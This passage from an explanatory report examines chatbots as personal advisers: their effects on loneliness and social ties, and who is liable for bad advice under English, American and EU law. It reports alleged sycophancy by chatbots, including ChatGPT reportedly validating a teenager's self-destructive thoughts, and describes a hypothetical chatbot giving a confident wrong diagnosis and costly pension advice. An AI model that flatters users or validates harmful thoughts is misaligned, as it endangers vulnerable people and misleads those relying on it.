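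There is even less evidence about congregations, as no study appears to have measured whether people now ask chatbots the questions they once asked a priest, an imam or a rabbi. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a poll of 1,505 American adults, found that respondents had less confidence in religious institutions than in technology companies or universities to help people adapt to AI. This does not show that people have stopped going to church. Displacement could matter a good deal, because a minister who hears about a bereavement can ask the congregation to visit or bring food, and a chatbot cannot. But many people who ask a chatbot about faith may belong to no congregation.

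### What Americans expect

More Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness than think they help. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 39% thought chatbots do more to hurt these users, 19% thought they do more to help, 14% thought they do neither, and 27% were not sure. Opinions about using chatbots for stress were more evenly divided, with 29% thinking they do more to hurt and 22% thinking they do more to help.

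Adults under 30 were the age group most likely to expect harm to lonely users (49%, against 23% who expected help). Among people aged 65 and over, 40% were unsure. Asian Americans were the only ethnic group more likely to expect help (37%) than harm (25%). Rainie and Anderson found broader pessimism, with 69% expecting AI to weaken the bonds between people, and about half of those expecting it to do so "a lot".

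These polls measure worry, and people have worried about most new forms of communication. Young adults' worry may come from seeing how chatbots affect their friends, or from the same alarming articles everyone else has read. The pessimism also contrasts with how people rate their own use. In the British poll, most people who had asked a chatbot for personal advice found it more helpful than friends and family.

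### Rehearsing conversations, and having no one to ask

A chatbot can also bring people together. Someone who dreads telling his parents that he has lost his job can practise first, and may then make a call he would otherwise have put off. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 24% of people who use language models had used them to rehearse personal encounters. While 18% of users thought AI had improved their social skills and 9% thought it had made them worse, most reported neither.

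How much it helps to rehearse a conversation with a chatbot depends on how realistic the rehearsal is. Parents may cry, change the subject or bring up an old grievance, so a chatbot that plays them as calm and understanding is poor preparation. A chatbot instructed to be difficult might work better. None of these studies measured whether people who rehearsed a conversation were more likely to have it. Researchers could easily test this by asking both sides a week later.

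The case for chatbots is also strong when a person has no one to ask. A recent widower who has moved to a new town, or a teenager whose parents would throw him out if they knew he was gay, gives up no human conversation by asking a chatbot. Osmonbekov reports that nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot in a New York pilot programme, and that loneliness fell. Lonely people often feel somewhat better with time anyway, so a pilot can't show how much of the improvement was due to the chatbot.

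Another article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes five experiments in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube did. An ordinary AI assistant helped only slightly. These experiments mostly concern relief soon after a brief conversation, which a chatbot can provide without giving the user a person to turn to later. The short time frame may explain why the results are more favorable to chatbots than those of the two-week trial with students.

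People with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI also seem to have lower well-being, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The chatbots may have failed them, or the unhappiest people with small networks may have been the most likely to try one. For these users, a sensible goal would be for the chatbot to help with the immediate problem and also suggest a person or group to contact, as some of the career services do.

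### What would have to be measured over years

The trials offer some evidence that norms about whom to ask for advice can change quickly. After five days, people were more accepting of asking chatbots for advice and care, and after three weeks, they preferred a chatbot that agreed with them nearly as much as friends and family as an advisor. But people were surveyed during or just after intensive use, and these attitudes may fade once the study ends. A social norm also depends on what people expect of one another. It will have changed when, for example, a man feels he is imposing on a friend by asking her about his divorce, or she wonders why he didn't ask ChatGPT first.

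There is less evidence on trust. Comfort with asking a friend for advice is related to trusting her, but someone can feel awkward about asking and still trust her enough to lend her his car. In the three-week trial, people who used the agreeing chatbot felt about as well understood by others as those who used the neutral one. In *Don't Talk to People Like They're Chatbots*, Cahn and Schneier (2024) worried that people would become suspicious of strangers who might be machines and would speak to each other as curtly as they speak to software. None of these trials tested whether either happens.

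To measure displacement, researchers would need to know what people would have done without a chatbot. One useful figure would be:

displacement rate = (problems taken to people without a chatbot − problems taken to people with one) ÷ problems taken to the chatbot

Suppose a man without a chatbot would take ten problems a year to friends. With one, he asks it about eight problems and takes seven to friends. The displacement rate is (10 − 7) ÷ 8, or about 0.38, so about three of his eight chatbot conversations replaced conversations with friends and the other five were additional. If the chatbot often suggested that he talk to his wife, he might take more problems to people than before, and the rate would be negative. The three problems he no longer takes to friends might be trivial, or they might be ones that would have led someone to visit him.

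Effects on social cohesion are harder to study because they involve people who never used the chatbot. If someone stops asking friends for help, those friends may feel less free to ask for help in return, and a trial that follows only the chatbot user would miss this. Researchers would have to assign whole groups, such as university residences or workplaces, to get a chatbot early or late, and survey everyone in them. They could ask each person whom they had asked for advice in the past month, who had asked them, and who would look after them if they were ill. Comparing the answers of those who asked and those who were asked would also show whether people had stopped confiding in each other or had only stopped telling researchers about it.

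Such a study would have to run for several years, because reduced contact may take a long time to end a friendship. It would also need a good comparison group, because researchers could otherwise easily blame chatbots for a decline that began long before them, as they could with the Reddit communities that were already shrinking. Thompson notes that face-to-face socialising among American teenagers has fallen by more than 40% this century, mostly before chatbots could give advice.

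## Who answers for bad advice

Suppose a 60-year-old man in Leeds notices that his hand trembles. He asks for advice and hears that he probably has Parkinson's disease and should stop work and cash in his whole £80,000 pension pot while he can still enjoy it. He quits his job and withdraws the money, then learns that the tremor is a side effect of his asthma inhaler. Even with no other income that year, he owes more than £11,000 in tax, nearly all of which he could have avoided by withdrawing the money over several years.

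His legal position depends on who advised him. In England, it looks roughly like this:

| | Doctor | Regulated financial adviser | Friend | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | General Medical Council | FCA | None | None |
| Duty of care | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Unsettled |
| Fiduciary duty | Not usually | Often, and FCA rules require the adviser to act in the client's best interests | No | None established |
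| Confidentiality | Yes, but a court can order disclosure | Yes, but a court can order disclosure | Little beyond a promise | Privacy law and the company's own policy, but a court can order disclosure |
| Insurance | Compulsory | Compulsory | None | None required for users' benefit |
| Complaint | The practice or hospital, the health ombudsman, the General Medical Council | The firm, then the Financial Ombudsman, and a compensation scheme if the firm has failed | None | The company |

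If a GP made the diagnosis, the man could sue for negligence. He would have to show that no responsible group of doctors would have acted as the GP did, and that the mistake caused his loss. He might recover lost wages but probably not the tax, because courts limit damages to the kind of risk the advice was meant to deal with, and people don't consult a GP about pensions.

A financial adviser would not have diagnosed the man, but would have had to ask about his income, tax and plans before recommending that he empty his pension. If the adviser had not asked, the man could have complained to the firm and then taken the case to the Financial Ombudsman for free, without hiring a lawyer.

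A friend who said the same things over a drink would almost certainly owe him nothing. One exception is *Chaudhry v Prabhakar* (1988), in which a woman asked a friend who seemed to know about cars to find her one that had never been in an accident. He recommended a car with a crumpled bonnet, and the Court of Appeal held him liable because he had taken on a specific task knowing that she relied on him.

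A chatbot might give the man the diagnosis and the pension advice in one conversation, which no licensed advisor would do. To sue the company for negligence, he would probably have to show that it had taken responsibility for the advice, but chatbot companies' terms generally tell users not to treat answers as a substitute for professional advice. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in Harvard Gazette's *‘If you’re boring, it’s good to know that you’re being boring.’* that it is much harder to hold anyone accountable when a medical chatbot is in charge, and that technology companies often use algorithms to minimise their responsibility.

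Companies can be liable for what their chatbots tell customers about their own services. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. That chatbot was answering on the airline's behalf about its own tickets, whereas a general-purpose chatbot answers questions about other companies' products and the user's own life.

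### Where information becomes regulated advice

British financial law mainly regulates advice that someone gives in the course of business about a particular investment. Explaining how pensions are taxed is information, and saying that most people shouldn't keep all their savings in cash is general advice, so neither needs a licence. A business normally needs one to advise someone to cash in a particular pension, but a friend giving the same advice does not.

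In its March 2026 perimeter report, which describes what it regulates, the FCA said that people who use general-purpose models such as ChatGPT or Claude for financial decisions "aren't receiving regulated advice" and have no protection from the Ombudsman or the compensation scheme. A model deployed specifically to give financial advice would probably need authorisation. The FCA distinguishes the two because general-purpose tools "aren't set up" to help people with financial decisions.

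Fatchett argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the regulator's conclusion deserves serious scrutiny, though he concedes that there are legal complications. Charlotte Hill, a partner at the law firm Katten, distinguishes general-purpose chatbots from services built to give investment advice, but also says the analysis depends on what a tool does rather than on its technology. That principle could weaken the FCA's position. If a chatbot asks the man his age, income and pension provider and then tells him to cash in the pension, it has performed much of an adviser's function, whatever its maker designed it to do.

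The FCA's line does have a practical advantage. If a company needed a licence whenever a user could get a recommendation from its chatbot, it might block the whole subject, including the sound general advice that many savers lack. The law already exempts newspapers whose main purpose isn't to give investment advice, even when a columnist recommends a fund. But users may tell a chatbot their salary, which a columnist wouldn't know about a reader.

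The Mills Review, published on 6 July 2026, recognised this difficulty. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Mills said that a chatbot's personal recommendations could blur the boundary, and that continuous, adaptive ones may start to look like regulated advice. He recommended that the FCA examine general-purpose models outside its remit within three to six months, which means by early January 2027 at the latest. According to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, the FCA could then amend its guidance, recommend a change in the law or leave things as they are.

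A change in the law looks unlikely for now. The Treasury and the FCA agreed on 30 April to study how AI affects the boundary, according to the minutes (HM Treasury, 2026). But on 22 October, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026).

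The boundary is clearer when software acts for the user. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could come under financial regulation if their products arrange borrowing, make payments or take investment decisions for consumers. The FCA may therefore regulate a chatbot that fills in and sends the form to cash in the man's pension, but not one that only tells him to do so.

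### American laws on AI therapy

In the United States, most of the new rules on chatbot advice concern mental health. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) counts five states that passed restrictions this year, after Illinois and Nevada in 2025, and notes that they largely rely on states' power to license therapists. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* covers Tennessee and Idaho, and the law firm Hooper Lundy describes the laws in Nebraska and Maine. The main laws, with one Californian bill, are:

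| State | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI | In force since 7 May 2025 |
| Nevada | Bars companies from offering AI built to provide mental health care | In force since 1 July 2025 |
| Illinois | Reserves therapy for licensed professionals | In force since August 2025 |
| California (AB 489) | Bars AI developers from implying that a system holds a health care licence | In force since 1 January 2026 |
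| Tennessee, Idaho | Bar chatbots from posing as qualified mental health professionals | Enacted in 2026 |
| Nebraska | Requires disclosure and bars services from claiming to be designed for professional mental health care | Enacted 14 April 2026 |
| Maine | Reserves therapy for licensed professionals | Enacted in 2026 |
| Colorado | Prohibits AI therapy chatbots and limits how therapists use AI | In force since 12 August 2026 |
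| California (SB 903) | Would reserve psychotherapy, including through AI, for licensed professionals | Still a bill in May 2026 |

California law already barred people from using words that falsely imply a medical or dental licence, and AB 489 extends that ban to AI developers, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. The pending SB 903 would also cover the service itself, not just how a company describes it, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026).

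These laws leave most everyday advice alone. Nevada's applies to software designed for mental health care, and Nebraska's restricts what a service can claim to be. A woman who asks ChatGPT whether to leave her husband is using a product that its maker doesn't sell as therapy, even if the conversation resembles a therapy session. The Illinois General Assembly also wanted to leave room for unlicensed human help. The purpose clause of its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* includes respecting access to community and faith-based support, so a priest may still counsel a parishioner.

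They also do little for someone who has already been harmed. In Illinois, a violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000, but the money goes to the state's licensing department, according to IDFPR (2025). The person who took the advice would have to sue separately.

Some of the laws may face constitutional challenges. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, the Supreme Court held that Colorado's ban on conversion therapy, as applied to a counselor who only talks with her clients, regulates speech based on viewpoint. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply a stricter test, rather than striking down the ban itself. A chatbot company could try a similar argument against a state that restricts what its chatbot discusses. A ban on falsely claiming a licence is probably safer, because governments have long been able to punish false commercial claims.

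### The European Union's rules

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Daws (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*, reports that the duties apply both to companies that provide AI systems and to those that deploy them. The rule would not have helped the man with the tremor, who knew he was talking to a chatbot.

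The EU's new product liability law could matter more. It expressly treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective product has to pay for the injury it causes, even if the maker was not careless. The law covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial losses such as an unnecessary tax bill.

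It is also unclear whether a wrong answer makes a chatbot defective. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was injured after following a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours. The columnist had meant minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The preamble to the EU's new product liability law also says that information is not a product. A chatbot company will presumably argue that its answers are information, while an injured user will argue that the fault lies in the software that produced them.

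### Lawsuits against chatbot makers

American courts have begun to face this question. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it, and declined to rule at that stage that its output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

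The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts and became his closest confidant. OpenAI replied that it designed ChatGPT to offer genuine help and was improving its safeguards for long conversations. Seven more suits against the company followed in California that November, over other deaths and mental health crises.

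The distinction between design and ideas could decide which kinds of bad advice lead to liability. A habit of agreeing with users comes from how a company trains and tests its model, so a lawyer can plausibly call it a design fault and use the company's own test results as evidence. A single wrong guess about a tremor looks more like the horseradish column. Even if the man overcame that problem, he would still have to prove that he would have kept his job and pension if the chatbot had answered well.

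These suits also concern extreme harm to vulnerable people, several of them minors, so they are a poor guide to how a court would treat an adult who lost money or left a marriage. American courts, like the EU's new law, generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial loss.

### Whether conversations stay private

A duty of confidentiality forbids an advisor from freely sharing what a client says, but it doesn't necessarily keep the conversation out of court. That takes a separate legal right called privilege. In England, privilege mainly protects dealings with lawyers, so a judge can order a GP to hand over medical notes. American federal courts also protect what patients tell licensed psychotherapists, under a 1996 Supreme Court ruling. Courts in both countries can make a friend testify about a private conversation.

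No legal privilege exists specifically for conversations with chatbots. In February 2026, one American judge let prosecutors read a defendant's exchanges with Claude, while another court protected the chatbot exchanges of a woman representing herself. Both rulings applied existing rules about preparing for litigation. Neither would help someone who had asked a chatbot about his drinking and later faced a custody dispute.

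A court can also order a company to disclose users' conversations in a lawsuit that doesn't involve those users. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give news publishers suing it over copyright 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Removing names helps, but people often describe their jobs, families and illnesses in enough detail for an acquaintance to recognise them.

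Sam Altman has called for conversations with AI to be protected like those with a doctor or lawyer. Robbins opposes this because human professionals earn the protection by accepting duties that chatbots don't have. A more modest step would be to stop companies from overstating how private these conversations are. One version of the bill before the Colorado General Assembly would have barred them from claiming that what users tell an AI system is confidential.

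The lack of privilege can also help the user. The man could produce an exact record of the chatbot's advice, whereas a friend or a hurried GP might dispute his account of what they said.

### What the main proposals would fix

Disclosure is the easiest proposal to carry out. On 19 October 2026, the FCA's Jessica Rusu called for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial answers from general-purpose chatbots (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). The FCA set no deadline (EconoTimes, 2026, *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*). Disclaimers could correct the widespread belief that official schemes would compensate users for bad advice. They would not improve the advice, and people are still swayed by a flattering reply when they know it comes from AI. A useful disclaimer would appear beside the recommendation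 and tell users that nobody would compensate them if it was wrong.

A duty of loyalty would address conflicts of interest. The law professor Jack Balkin has argued that companies holding people's personal data should owe them duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. Such a duty would bar a chatbot company from steering users towards a sponsor or training its model to prolong their conversations. Critics reply that directors already owe duties to their company and its shareholders, who may profit from those practices. But financial firms have shareholders too, and regulators still make them act in their clients' interests.

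Loyalty to someone's interests can also require disagreeing with them. At the event the Harvard Gazette covered, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain asked whether people would turn down a chatbot that kept them on track towards their own long-term goals. The difficulty is deciding who determines those goals. A duty of loyalty also doesn't cover honest mistakes, and the man's chatbot may have made one.

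Testing before release could catch mistakes that would otherwise reach millions of users. The FCA already lets financial firms test their uses of AI under its supervision (FCA, 2026), but a general-purpose chatbot can reach savers without going through that process. Tests would have to include real people, because the models in the Oxford trial did much better alone than with users. Test results can also go out of date in weeks, because companies change their models and instructions after release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

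Referring users to a human helps with what the chatbot can't see. A pharmacist would probably have asked the man which medicines he took. California already requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. But people will learn to ignore referrals if a chatbot makes too many, and a referral is useless if nobody is available to see them. New FCA rules may make financial advice a little easier to get. From 2 June 2027, firms will find it easier to give regulated advice on a single decision about pensions or savings, according to Wraight's *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* (2026). The man could then pay for advice on one question, without a review of all his finances.

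Of the proposals, independent audits best fit the problem of shared errors. No single user can tell that a chatbot gives everyone the same bad tip, but an auditor who puts the same few hundred questions to each chatbot every month could. Which? has shown that outsiders can do this without a company's help. Auditors with access to training records could also look for commercial bias. But an audit changes little unless a regulator can act on the results or users can switch to a better product. The FCA wants financial firms' reports of major incidents to include serious AI failures and near misses, but that leaves out general-purpose chatbots.

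The most ambitious proposal is to build a different advisor. Mills's public-interest service for money would give people an alternative with no products to sell. Ghosh and colleagues argue more broadly for replacing the all-purpose chatbot with tools built for particular tasks, with institutional safeguards. A hospital or a professional body could run such a tool and answer for its mistakes. But it would have to compete with a chatbot already on the user's phone. The man asked about both his health and his pension, and a health service's tool would have sent him elsewhere for advice on the pension.

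### The risk of removing help

Strict rules on chatbot advice could hurt people who have no other advisor, such as British savers with too little money to interest a financial advisor and Americans who can't afford a doctor. A ban would deprive them of a useful source of advice, while wealthy people would still see professionals.

This objection is weaker against existing laws than against a general ban. An Illinois resident who can't find a therapist can still talk to ChatGPT about her anxiety, but she can't get a chatbot that a company built and sells as therapy without a licensed professional. The law may restrict the wrong products. Therabot, which Dartmouth College researchers built to deliver therapy, produced promising results in a randomised trial in 2025. A law that blocks tested products of this kind could push people towards general-purpose chatbots that nobody has tested for therapy.

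Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care, could also end free services that benefit users overall. Suppose a free chatbot's advice is worth £20 a year to the average user, but each year one user in 10,000 loses £50,000 by following it. The losses average £5 per user, so users as a group come out £15 ahead. If the company earns £2 a year per user, it can't afford to cover the losses and will withdraw the service or start charging for it.

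Another option is to make a company liable only for losses that reasonable care would have prevented. Suppose that better testing would cost £1 per user and prevent half the losses. A company that never has to pay for harm has little reason to spend the money. Under this rule, it would spend £1 to avoid paying £2.50, keep the other £1 as profit and go on offering free advice. Users would then be £17.50 ahead on average.

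This rule depends on courts knowing what reasonable care looks like, which is one reason to develop standard tests and audits. It would also leave one user in 20,000 with a £50,000 loss and no compensation. Britain's financial compensation scheme charges all regulated firms a levy to pay the customers of firms that fail. Chatbot companies could pay into a similar fund to help these users, with a cap on each claim so that the cost didn't drive free services out of the market.
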